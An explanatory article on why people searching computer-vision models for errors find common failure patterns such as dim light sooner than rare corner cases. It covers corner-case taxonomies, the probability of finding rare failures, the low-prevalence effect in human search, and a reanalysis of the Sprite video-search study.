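# Human-guided search for corner cases in computer-vision models: why rare failures are harder to find than common error patterns

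## What a corner case is and how people search for one

In computer vision, a corner case is an unusual input on which a model is likely to fail. Computer-vision models learn from labelled pictures to recognise things a camera records, such as pedestrians, stop signs and workers in hard hats. People who build or buy these models search for their mistakes. They tend to find errors associated with dim light or cluttered backgrounds quickly, but they can miss errors that occur only in odd scenes for a whole round of testing.

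A model that detects workers in construction-site video might start to miss people every evening as the light fades. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) describes a similar real scene, in which a group of people walked into a dark part of the picture and the share of frames with a correct head count fell along with the brightness around them. The construction-site model might also miss a man lying on his back under a pipe, which happens only once in hours of footage. Anyone who skims the evening video will see the dim-light misses repeatedly, but a tester will find the other miss only by looking at the few seconds in which it occurs. Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, saw a similar split when they asked people to search construction-site video for errors. Dim and visually busy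 scenes were common in the footage and easy to find, while rarer patterns were harder to find.

The models in these studies do different tasks. In image classification, a model gives the whole picture one or more labels from a fixed list. One classifier in the study by Song and colleagues labeled each frame small, medium, large or no worker, according to how large the worker looked. In object detection, a model draws a box around each object and labels the box, so it can also miss an object or box one that isn't there. Both kinds of model attach a confidence score to each answer, usually between 0 and 1, though an answer with a high score can still be wrong. Song and colleagues treat a top score between roughly 0.4 and 0.7 as a sign that the model is unsure.

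An error pattern is a group of mistakes that share a feature a person can describe, such as motion blur or a half-hidden object. A slice is a set of images that share a feature, whether or not the model got them right. For example, the blurred frames that the model got wrong form an error pattern within the slice of all blurred frames. Only a slice has a failure rate, the share of its images that the model gets wrong, because an error pattern contains nothing but mistakes. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) defines a bug as a describable group of images whose failure rate is far above the model's usual one.

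### How common, and common where?

A condition's frequency is the share of images that show it, which is separate from the model's failure rate on those images. In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 frames are dim and the model fails on 5% of them, which gives 100 errors. Four frames show the man under the pipe, and the model fails on all four. The failure rate on these four frames is twenty times higher, but they produce one twenty-fifth as many errors. A tester who counts errors will conclude that dim light is the model's big weakness, which is true in the sense that dim frames produce more errors.

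A figure like 2,000 out of 10,000 depends on which collection of images is counted. It could be the training data, from which the model learned; the pool that the tester searches; or the images that the model processes in deployment, meaning actual use. The pool is often an evaluation set, the labelled images that people use to measure performance. A condition can be rare in one collection and common in another.

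Night driving shows how far apart they can lie. Tu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *DriveDiTFit*, compared five well-known driving datasets and found no night images at all in KITTI, 9.9% in Waymo's dataset, 11.6% in nuScenes, 19.0% in Zenseact and 40.4% in BDD100K. For an experiment on gaps in test data, *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes a deliberately lopsided test set: 1,000 day images and 100 night images from BDD100K, for a detector that had learned from that dataset's training portion. On American roads, about a quarter of travel happens after dark, according to FHWA's *Nighttime Visibility Overview*, a page from the Federal Highway Administration. So night makes up around 40% of the collection behind the detector, 9% of the pool and perhaps 25% of deployment. (Perhaps, because a share of travel is only a rough stand-in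 for a share of camera frames, and a van that delivers bread at noon will see almost no night.)

The amount of night footage in the training data affects how well the model performs at night. The share of night footage in the pool affects how soon a tester finds the failures. How often people drive after dark determines how many of those failures affect people on the road.

Claims about training data need to specify the exact dataset. Semantic segmentation means labelling every pixel in an image, which is laborious. *See Clearer at Night* (2019) notes that most mainstream datasets for this task, including the widely used Cityscapes, had no night images. BDD100K had plenty, but BDD10K, its companion set with pixel labels, had only 32 night images. Someone who trained a segmentation model on BDD10K and quoted the 40% figure would be badly wrong about the model's training data.

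Events that are rare on the road can also make up the whole pool. The driverless-car company Waymo built such a pool on purpose. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the selection method on logs covering 6,391,012 miles. Automatic rules and a language model that can read images narrowed these to 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the driving. The published dataset of 4,021 short segments consists entirely of such scenes.

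Pools can also become skewed unintentionally. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, counted the clips in MM-AU, a large collection of dashcam accidents, and found collisions in 9,142 (93.6%) and none in 626. People collect dashcam footage mostly to document crashes, so they keep few clips of harmless skids and near-misses. A tester who assumed this pool represented real driving would think that nearly every hazard ends in a collision.

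### The taxonomies, and a proposal to replace them

Autonomous-driving researchers have worked extensively on defining corner cases, but they don't agree on a definition. Bolte and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, required a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". By that standard, a deer qualifies if it is on the road but not if it is in a distant field. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, adopted this definition and sorted corner cases into five levels, from those that should be simplest for software to detect as abnormal to those that should be most complex.

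| Level | What is unusual | Example from Breitenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The recorded image itself | A leaf lands on the windscreen, or the setting sun blinds the camera |
| Domain | The general surroundings | A car from continental Europe arrives in Britain, where everyone drives on the left |
| Object | A single thing | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Familiar things in an odd place or number | A storm has brought a tree down on the road |
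| Scenario | A course of events over several frames | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

The scenario level has three subtypes. Overtaking a cyclist is "risky" because it is familiar but could end in a collision. Joining a motorway is "novel" if it never appeared in the training data, even though it is not especially dangerous. The person behind the trailer is "anomalous" because the situation is both new and dangerous. Manalu and colleagues still used this scheme in 2026, building their benchmark of 1,709 dashcam clips around the scenario level because a viewer needs several frames to recognise such events.

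Other definitions use different criteria. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) defines a corner case as infrequent *or* critical, so a common but dangerous situation qualifies. It also describes "method-layer" cases, in which the model itself reaches its limits, for instance because of gaps in its training data. These are hard to list in advance because people have to study the model, rather than the road, to find them. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) uses rarity in the training data to explain why corner cases are so difficult. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) combines rarity with wrong decisions that could cause severe accidents, which is the closest of these definitions to what someone searching for errors wants. One practitioner quoted in that paper asked for more cases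 like a car driving at high speed through heavy fog at night and meeting a black animal on the road. Testers can easily think of night, fog and animals separately, but they lack cases that combine them.

Corner cases can be common under the taxonomy of Breitenstein and colleagues, which describes departures from a presumed normal state (daylight, dry weather, a known city). One of their domain-level examples is a busy street that is "rainy and dark", which many drivers meet every week in winter. Dim light counts as a corner case under this scheme, even though it is one of the most common conditions a camera will meet. A claim that testers "found corner cases" may therefore refer to common conditions.

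Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to lists of examples altogether. Their favourite target is the traffic jam. The five-level taxonomy files a rush-hour jam under scene-level anomalies, yet the most automated systems from BMW and Daimler at the time operated *only* in traffic jams. Their alternative ignores how strange a scene looks to a person and asks how likely it is under the training data. Write x for the image and y for its correct label. The pair is a corner case if

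P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of images and labels in the training set. They then separate three types:

- In a covariate case the look of the whole image is new but the things in it are familiar, as with snow for a model that learned only from dry streets.
- In a semantic case one part of the image shows a new kind of object while the rest looks ordinary. The bear belongs here.
- In an observability case the image doesn't contain the necessary information, and the driver or software must supply it from earlier frames or general knowledge. A child hidden behind a parked car is the standard worry.

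Most pixel and domain cases are reclassified as covariate cases, and object cases are reclassified as semantic ones. Whether the fallen tree is a corner case depends on the model, since it no longer counts as one if the model recognises trees wherever they are.

Under this definition, a scene is a corner case only relative to a training set. The same night street is a corner case for a model trained on Cityscapes and an ordinary input for one trained on BDD100K, and it would stop being a corner case for the first model if night images were added to its training set. That seems right, and it solves the traffic-jam problem. But nobody can observe P directly in a collection of photographs, so Schmidt and colleagues estimate it. One of their methods turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images lie close together, and measures how far a new image lies from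 its fiftieth-nearest neighbour in the training set. This requires the training set, which an outside tester of a commercial model seldom has.

The definition also doesn't require the model to fail. Rarity and difficulty are separate properties. An input is rare if the training data contains few similar examples, and hard if it lacks the information needed for a sure answer, as when a wall hides all but a worker's elbow. In tests by Schmidt and colleagues, thin fog had only a minor effect on accuracy even though it was absent from the training data. An unfamiliar image that the model handles well can therefore mislead someone looking for errors.

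### The search, step by step

In human-guided search, a person chooses where to look for errors, judges the results and redirects the search. AdaVision, a tool built by Gao and colleagues, is a good example because its stages are easy to see. A tester might use it to find out when a detector misses stop signs.

1. Choose a pool. AdaVision draws on LAION-5B, a collection of some five billion images with captions. A tester could equally use a week of dashcam video.
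2. Choose where in the pool to look. The tester types "stop sign", and the tool fetches the images whose embeddings lie closest to that of the phrase. (It uses CLIP, a model that places text and pictures in the same space of embeddings.)
3. Inspect what comes back, with the detector's output beside each image.
4. Judge each one as a pass, a fail or off-topic. The tool then blends the embeddings of up to three relevant images, failures by preference, with that of the phrase and searches again. The next batch contains more pictures that resemble the failures, and the tester goes back to inspecting.
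5. Form a failure hypothesis, a description in words of a group on which the model seems to do worse, such as "stop signs in snow".
6. Test the hypothesis on new images that fit the description.

Testers are apt to skip the last step, and they shouldn't. The images that suggested the hypothesis came to the tester's notice *because* the detector failed on them, so a high failure rate among them proves little. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, give the check a simple form:

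gap = accuracy on all images of the class − accuracy on the images that fit the description.

The hypothesis counts as correct if the model's overall score exceeds its score on the described group by more than a threshold chosen beforehand, say 20 percentage points. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a model scores 70% overall and 33% on the group, so the hypothesis passes with a gap of 37 points. To estimate the gap for each real hypothesis, they hand-labelled up to 40 matching images and compared them with 100 images of the class. A tester might see a model miss ten snowy signs in a row and suspect that it does worse in snow. That hypothesis could still fail the test if the model missed those signs because something covered half of each one.

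*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) summarises an account by Cabrera and colleagues of how people make sense of a model. Its stages are much the same: people collect examples and outputs, group them, form hypotheses and assess them. The pool of images is chosen before any of these stages and limits what people can find. If it contains no stop sign in snow, they won't find one later, however skilled they are. This is a limit on coverage, a term writers often use in two senses without distinguishing them. It can mean how many of the situations a model will be used in are represented in a set of images, or how many of the ways the model can fail are represented.

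Sorting the pool by confidence in step 2 and checking the lowest scores first will find errors made with low confidence, but not those made with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls the first kind known unknowns and the second kind unknown unknowns. Its example is a training set in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. A model trained on it can learn to tell the animals apart by colour alone. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence, and a tester who works upwards from the lowest scores reaches that picture last. If a detector misses a worker completely, it may produce no box, and then there is no score to sort by.

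Lakkaraju and colleagues search for such errors by assuming that they cluster. If a model gets one white dog wrong, it will probably get similar ones wrong too, so each error found helps locate others. They also assume that the recorded features can distinguish the clusters, and note that otherwise no learning method would beat blind search. White dogs fit both assumptions. The man under the pipe appears only once in hours of video, and there are no similar errors nearby that could lead a searcher to him.

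## Why frequent conditions are found first

A tester who does not know when the man under the pipe appears can only look at images at random. Simple arithmetic gives the odds of finding him that way and explains why misses in dim light turn up much sooner.

### The odds in a random search

Say that a condition has frequency p in the pool and that the model's failure rate on it is q. One random image then has a chance of p × q of being a failure of that kind. Over n random images, the tester can expect this many failures:

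npq

The chance of seeing at least one of them is

1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

This formula starts from the chance that none of the n images is such a failure. Each image has a 1 − pq chance of not being one.

In an invented example, 10% of the images in the pool were taken in low light, and the model fails on 15% of them. Only 0.05% of the images show a man under a pipe, but the model fails on 60% of those.

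| Random images viewed | Low-light failures expected | Odd-scene failures expected | Chance of seeing the odd scene fail at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 30 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 150 | 3 | 95% |

After 2,000 images, the tester has found about 30 low-light failures and, more likely than not, none involving the man. The tester needs about 10,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing the model miss him, but only 200 for the same chance of seeing a low-light failure.

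Even that is optimistic, because one failure doesn't establish a pattern. A tester who sees the model miss the man once may dismiss it as chance, and will need a second case before suspecting that pipes are involved. The chance of seeing two or more such failures in 2,000 images is 12%, and raising it to 95% takes nearly 16,000 images.

Frequency matters more than failure rate in these calculations because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. The model fails on 15% of low-light images, so even a scene on which it always fails has a failure rate only 6.7 times as high. Frequencies can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, and here they differ by a factor of 200. Testers won't necessarily find every common condition early, though. If the model failed on just 0.1% of low-light images, those failures would make up one in 10,000 images, compared with three in 10,000 for the man under the pipe,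 so the tester would probably find the man first.

Odd scenes that each seem negligible can together cause more failures than a common condition. Suppose the pool contains a hundred different odd scenes, each with the same frequency and failure rate as the man under the pipe, and never two in one image. Together they make up 5% of the pool and cause 60 failures in 2,000 images, twice as many as low light. The tester would see only about 45 of the hundred scenes fail, and about 33 of those would fail just once. The number that fail just once also helps in estimating how many scenes remain unseen. The tester would have 30 similar low-light failures and about 60 others, with hardly any two alike, and would naturally list "low light" first in the bug report and "miscellaneous" below it, even though the miscellaneous errors are the larger problem.

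### Video frames come in runs

The formula treats the images as independent draws, but neighbouring video frames are far from independent. At 30 frames per second, 2,000 consecutive frames cover only 67 seconds of one afternoon.

Suppose the man is in view for one second at a time, or 30 frames. At a frequency of 0.05%, he appears about once every 33 minutes. A tester who picks 2,000 frames at random from a very long archive still has roughly a 45% chance of seeing the model miss him, compared with about 3% for a tester who watches 2,000 frames in a row. Both see 0.6 failures on average, but in continuous footage the failures come in bursts of about 18, with long gaps between them.

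Consecutive frames can carry far less information than the same number of independent frames, as examples from related fields show. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) considers software that tracks its own position from successive scans. If the errors on neighbouring scans have a correlation of 0.99, the correct margin of error on the average of 1,000 scans is thirteen times as wide as it would be if the scans were independent, so the 1,000 scans are equivalent to fewer than six independent ones. In *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), which concerns image quality in reconstructed video, the correlation time was about 6 frames for one video and 47 for a more slowly changing one. By that measure, 2,000 consecutive frames are equivalent to about 330 independent frames in the first video and 43 in the second. A detector's mistakes would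 have their own correlation time, which a tester would have to measure.

Counting events is safer than counting frames. In *ExSample*, a system for finding objects in large video archives, Moll, Stonebraker and colleagues (2020) count a traffic light once even if it appears in two frames several seconds apart. They found that objects of a single type stay in view for tens to thousands of frames. A car's camera may record a red light for minutes while the car waits, but a green light for only seconds. The share of frames that show a condition therefore depends on both how often it happens and how long it lasts. At 30 frames per second, a detector produces 18,000 wrong frames if it labels a parked digger as a worker for ten minutes and 30 if it misses a man for one second, but each error is one event.

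The same applies to margins of error. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) reports tests of video models on 27,000 trials, many of them cut from the same videos and so sharing a scene, lighting and actor. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole videos at random, keeping all the trials from each one together. A tester with ten hours of footage from one building site and ten minutes from each of twenty others could draw whole sites in the same way.

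### Tools that change the odds

Testers rarely search completely at random. They can raise the share of odd scenes among the images they look at by running a query, filtering by confidence or viewing the images in clusters.

A text query can make a rare scene much more frequent among the images a tester sees. If the tester types "man lying under a pipe" and one in five of the results shows the scene, its frequency rises from 0.05% to 20%. The tester then has a 92% chance of seeing a failure in twenty images, and would need about 8,500 random images for the same chance. But the tester must first think of the scene, and the retrieval software must recognise it. If the software returns plumbers standing beside pipes, the query hasn't helped.

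A tester can use a confidence filter without any such idea. Suppose the filter keeps the 10% of images with the lowest scores, and these include 80% of the failures on the man. Each filtered image is then eight times as likely to be one of these failures as a randomly chosen one, and viewing 2,000 filtered images gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. If instead the model is confidently wrong and only 2% of the failures fall below the cut, the chance is 11%, much lower than if the tester had picked 2,000 images at random.

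There is evidence that low scores often point to rare things. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studied models that hand their doubtful cases to a person. One model learned to spot collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, of which only 3.21% showed the condition. When it could hand over 10% of all scans, a method that relied on the model's own top score passed on 48.3% of the scans with a collapsed lung, nearly five times as many as random selection would. But about half of those scans stayed with the model, and the 48.3% includes any scans the model would have classified correctly. "Collapsed lung" was also a label the model had learned to use, whereas a model may have no label for what makes the man under the pipe an unusual example of "worker".

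Some systems train a small model to pick out the frames worth inspecting. Moll and colleagues point out that this requires labelled examples, and that for a rare object, collecting them can take as much work as the search itself. One such system, BlazeIt, uses random sampling when it has too few examples. Their method divides the video into chunks and spends more time on those where it has recently found new objects. It needed half as many frames as random sampling on average, and a sixth as many at best. Because it relies on earlier finds, it helps little with objects that appear only once.

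A cluster view groups similar images and shows the tester a few from each group, so a small group gets as much attention as a large one. If the odd scene were one of fifty groups, it would make up 2% of what the tester sees, forty times its share of the pool. But a pool of 2,000 images contains, on average, only one picture of the man, which is too few to form a group. The software will probably put that picture with other pictures of pipes, where the tester may never open it.

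### Missing what is on the screen

This assumes the tester recognises every failure that comes up. If the tester notices only a share h of them, the expected number found is npqh, and h tends to be lower for rare failures.

People who search pictures for a target miss it more often when few of the pictures contain one, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like those at airport security. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that these people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

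Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked twenty young adults to look for a tool among up to 18 grey, blurred objects such as toys, birds and fruit. Half had an extra key to take back their previous answer.

| Share of images with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
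| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the people with the extra key had missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets, much like the others, so many of the misses came from pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that low prevalence might not be a general cause of high miss rates. They thought it unlikely to explain errors by radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

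That prediction hasn't held up well. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of the scans. The 14 radiologists, who didn't know which scans were planted, missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence, but doctors would probably take more care with patients they believe are real, which would lower the miss rate in the clinic.

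People seem to miss extremely rare targets even more often. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that came up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that came up less than 0.15% of the time. The man under the pipe, at 0.05%, falls in the rarer group. If a tester noticed 70% of the failures on him, as in the 2005 experiment, the chance of finding at least one in 2,000 random images would drop from 45% to 34%. If the tester noticed only 27%, the chance would drop to 15%.

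The effect is robust, but its size depends on the task. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity (how well people can tell targets from other things) from the criterion (how much evidence they want before they report a target). Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity but shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations. This is a very large effect, though smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. People can evidently still recognise a rare target but become reluctant to report it. They may also search less thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews work in which people looked directly at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer. However, *Visual Search of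 Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

### Does this apply to people checking a model?

Watching raw footage for workers whom a detector has missed is much like the searches in these experiments. Watching road videos for hazards is a similar task, and drivers who do it overlook rare hazards. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found that this happens even when the hazards are highly dangerous. Checking images on which the model has already drawn its boxes is a somewhat different task, because the boxes direct the viewer's attention.

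In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues asked participants whether an image of ten letter-like shapes contained a perfect T. A blue box, supposedly from a machine-learning model, marked the T, but the researchers had planted mistakes. In one experiment, 208 people worked with a "model" that was right between 50% and 95% of the time.

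When the model boxed the wrong letter and there was no T, people only had to look inside the box to catch the error. Nearly everyone did so when the model was right half the time. When it was right 95% of the time, people did significantly worse, although each person saw only two such errors, so the scores are rough. When the model failed to mark a T, people did badly at every level of accuracy, and were less likely to find it than people in an earlier experiment who had no boxes. People who rely on a detector's boxes to check it may therefore be worse at finding missed objects than people who look at the bare image. Among people whose model was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy judged 67% of its errors correctly, compared with 85% for those who estimated it about right.

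A larger follow-up with 587 people had mixed results. When a model made only one type of error, its accuracy had no significant effect on how many errors people caught, though the number caught trended downwards for wrong boxes and missed Ts as accuracy rose. When a model made both of these errors and most were missed Ts, people caught fewer missed Ts at 90% accuracy than at 70%. But when most were wrong boxes, people caught more wrong boxes at 90%. The direct evidence therefore supports a prevalence effect for model errors, but not a uniform one. It also concerns how often a model errs overall, whereas testers often need to find a rare kind of error among many common ones. The search game is a better guide to that problem because its players looked for common and rare items at the same time.

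The effect can also get into the labels used to score a model. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven students missed slightly more, because a vote only helps when each voter is right more often than wrong. If the people who label an evaluation set and the detector both overlook the man under the pipe, the frame counts as a success and the failure doesn't appear in the results, however often he appears in the pool.

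Pesenti and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% for those who saw an even mix and 79% for those who saw few smooth galaxies. After a long run of identical answers, people seem to have doubted themselves and wrongly switched.

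The difference may lie in what people expected. Epping's students knew the proportion of cancerous cells before each block, while Pesenti's participants got the same instructions whatever the proportion, and no feedback. Caruso and colleagues likewise found a larger prevalence effect when people learned after each image whether they had been right, which repeatedly showed them how rare the targets were. Most testers know that a good model makes few mistakes, but nobody tells them when they have overlooked one, so their miss rates are probably lower than those in experiments with constant feedback.

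Seeing a failure may sharpen people's attention, but perhaps not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people checked AI agents' work, some of which contained defects with no outward sign. Directly after an obvious failure, people resolved 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The samples are tiny and the work wasn't visual, but a tester who sees hundreds of correct frames between failures would be at an even greater disadvantage.

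Researchers have had trouble getting rid of the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done on those, but it also led to more false alarms. Epping and colleagues had a similar result with 290 participants on a commercial labelling platform, where 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these cells, but raised more false alarms, when 50% of the images that came with feedback were cancerous than when 20% were.

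A test team could do the same by mixing known failures into the images under review and telling reviewers which ones they missed. Extra false alarms matter less here than in a cancer clinic, since rechecking a suspect frame takes a few seconds.

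## The Sprite experiment: searching video with and without charts

Song and colleagues ran their construction-site study to test whether charts of a model's scores help people find its errors in video. They randomly split twenty employees of a large technology company into two groups of ten. Both groups used Sprite, a web tool for building vision models from video, and could run database queries and browse the results in a grid. Only one group also had a timeline and a scatterplot. That group captured two to three times as many images and found a wider range of error patterns. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that charts help people find rare errors.

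The footage came from a YouTube channel about the construction of a hospital. Six videos of 30 to 40 minutes yielded about 3,000 frames each, or about 18,000 in all. Participants spent 20 minutes looking for errors by the worker-size classifier and another 20 looking for errors by a worker detector. The classifier was 91.7% accurate and the detector 95.04%. If those figures held across all the footage, about 1,500 frames had a wrong size label and about 900 had a detection error. Errors were therefore easy to find, but finding many different kinds was harder.

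About two-thirds of the participants had never built a vision model. They described what they wanted to see, and a researcher told them what query to type. A query could, for example, fetch every frame in which the detector had found a worker with a score above 0.9. Queries worked on the models' outputs, not the content of the picture, so nobody could ask for dim frames directly. Yuan (2025) describes a later tool, VibE, that lets people search for a concept, as AdaVision does.

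Participants recorded a find by pointing at the image and saying "capture". They also guessed what had confused the model, and the researchers sorted these guesses into 11 error patterns.

### How the charts point to errors

The timeline plots a model's score for each frame against time. If a worker walks across the site for a minute and the detector's score drops sharply for three seconds in the middle, the worker was probably still in view, so the tester should check those three seconds. One participant went straight to the stretches where the score fluctuated. Another found one wrong frame and then eight similar ones nearby.

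This reasoning predates Sprite. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) looked for "flicker", detections that appear in one frame but not in the frames before and after. A detector may mistake a hand for a face for an instant, but it usually keeps detecting a real face from frame to frame. Less often, it misses a real face for a single frame. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) reports that similar checks caught errors as high as the 94th percentile of confidence, which people would have missed if they inspected only low scores.

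However, a steady error, such as missing the man under the pipe in every frame, leaves the detector's score flat, so the timeline gives users no reason to stop there. People are also inclined to trust steady results. In *IKIWISI*, Islam, Reza and colleagues (2025) had 15 people judge models from a grid with a row for each object and a column for each video frame. Cells were green where the model reported the object and red where it didn't. Everyone checked single cells that differed from their neighbours. In rows of one colour, people often checked only the first cell or two, and they formed a good opinion of the model before looking closely. As a partial remedy, users can add an object they know is absent, such as a chair. A full green row then reveals a steady false report, but this check can't reveal a steady miss.

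The scatterplot shows each image as a point positioned by two scores. For example, the horizontal axis might show the classifier's score for "large worker" and the vertical axis the detector's score for any worker. A point near the top but in the middle of the horizontal range is an image with a high detector score for a worker but an ambiguous classifier score for the worker's size. Participants could also look for conflicts between the models, such as a frame that the classifier labelled "no worker" although the detector had found one.

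Borderline scores are a useful signal, but not the best available. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) compared two ways of finding errors in a model that reads data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. One was Fixy, software that flags predictions with improbable features. On average, 82% of the ten predictions Fixy ranked as most suspicious were errors, against 42% of predictions picked for having scores near a threshold. Fixy also found errors with confidence as high as 95%.

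Sprite's query language could filter on several models at once, so the group without charts could also have looked for conflicts, but they would have had to think of the right query first. The scatterplot showed the conflicts as a group of points off to one side.

### What each group found

Song and colleagues report averages over the 11 patterns, with standard deviations in brackets here.

| Average per error pattern | Queries only | Queries and charts |
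|---|---|---|
| Classification: images captured | 6.36 (7.59) | 20.27 (16.14) |
| Classification: people who found the pattern | 3.63 (2.5) | 5.63 (2.46) |
| Detection: images captured | 14.45 (15.37) | 32.45 (32.81) |
| Detection: people who found the pattern | 4.27 (2.49) | 6.36 (3.13) |

Multiplying these averages by 11 gives totals that aren't stated in the paper. In the classification task, the chart group captured about 223 images and the other group about 70. The same calculation for people gives 62 finds for the chart group and 40 for the other, where a find means that one person captured at least one image of one pattern. Dividing these totals by the ten people in each group gives the number of patterns each person found on average.

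| Calculated from the averages | Queries only | Queries and charts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: total images | 70 | 223 | 3.2 |
| Classification: patterns found per person | 4.0 | 6.2 | 1.55 |
| Classification: images per find | 1.75 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Detection: total images | 159 | 357 | 2.2 |
| Detection: patterns found per person | 4.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Detection: images per find | 3.4 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

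The charts increased the number of images much more than the number of patterns. In the classification task, a person with charts captured an image every 54 seconds on average, compared with nearly three minutes for a person without them. But most of that gain came from capturing more images of each pattern. Those extra images may add little information, because Sprite takes about one frame per second, and a worker who stands half-hidden for nine seconds can supply nine captures of one event. The totals may also count an image twice if two people captured it.

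The standard deviations offer another way to look at breadth. In the detection task they are about as large as the averages, so a few patterns must have supplied most of the images. If xᵢ is the number of images captured for pattern i, then

(Σxᵢ)² ÷ Σxᵢ²

gives the number of equally common patterns that would produce the same degree of unevenness. It would be 11 if every pattern had the same number of images and 1 if they all showed a single pattern. For classification, the figure rises from about 4.8 without charts to 7.0 with them. For detection it barely moves, from about 5.4 to 5.7. Each chart user found more patterns in the detection task, but the images that the group collected were hardly more varied overall.

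The gain in patterns per person could be due to chance. Song and colleagues ran no significance test on these counts, and their standard deviations can't be used for one because they measure variation between patterns, not between people. With ten people per group, a gain of 2.2 patterns would pass the usual significance test if the standard deviation among people in the same group were below about 2.3. A standard deviation that small is plausible, but so is a larger one if a few people found two patterns and others found ten.

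The researchers did run significance tests on the questionnaires. The median usability score was 77.5 out of 100 with charts and 70.25 without, a significant difference. Participants also rated the work from 1 to 5. Median mental demand was 3 with charts and 4 without, and median effort was 2.5 with charts and 3 without. Both differences were barely significant, as the test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.046 and 0.038. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for asking five such questions. The groups didn't differ significantly in physical demand, time pressure or stress.

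### Were the scarce patterns rare?

Some patterns were much easier to find than others. The table marks the ones Song and colleagues identify as easy or scarce in each task.

| Error pattern | Classification | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image | Scarce | Scarce |
| Low light | Easy | – |
| Small worker in a wide view | – | Easy |
| Noisy background | Easy | Easy |
| Worker partly hidden or cut off | Easy | Easy |
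| Split screen | – | Scarce |
| Object with a worker's size and colour | Easy | Easy |
| Model doesn't know the worker's uniform | – | – |
| Motion blur or overlapping images | – | – |
| Worker in an unusual posture | Scarce | – |
| Model doesn't recognise the human body | Scarce | – |

The Sprite paper's explanation, that the easy scenes were common in the videos, fits the discovery formula but doesn't test it, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 18,000 frames were dim, greyscale or split. In one passage, it describes scarcer patterns as those that were less common in the video or that only a few participants identified, and the second criterion makes scarce patterns hard to find by definition.

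Few people captured greyscale images, but such images may not have been rare. The models may have handled them well, or people may have captured some and blamed the error on a cluttered background. The patterns come from participants' guesses, which Song and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Two of the patterns don't describe an image. For example, nobody can count the frames in which a model "doesn't recognise the human body" without first finding the model's mistakes, so this pattern has an error count but no frequency. Someone could have labelled a random sample of frames for the other nine patterns and compared each pattern's frequency with the number of people who found it.

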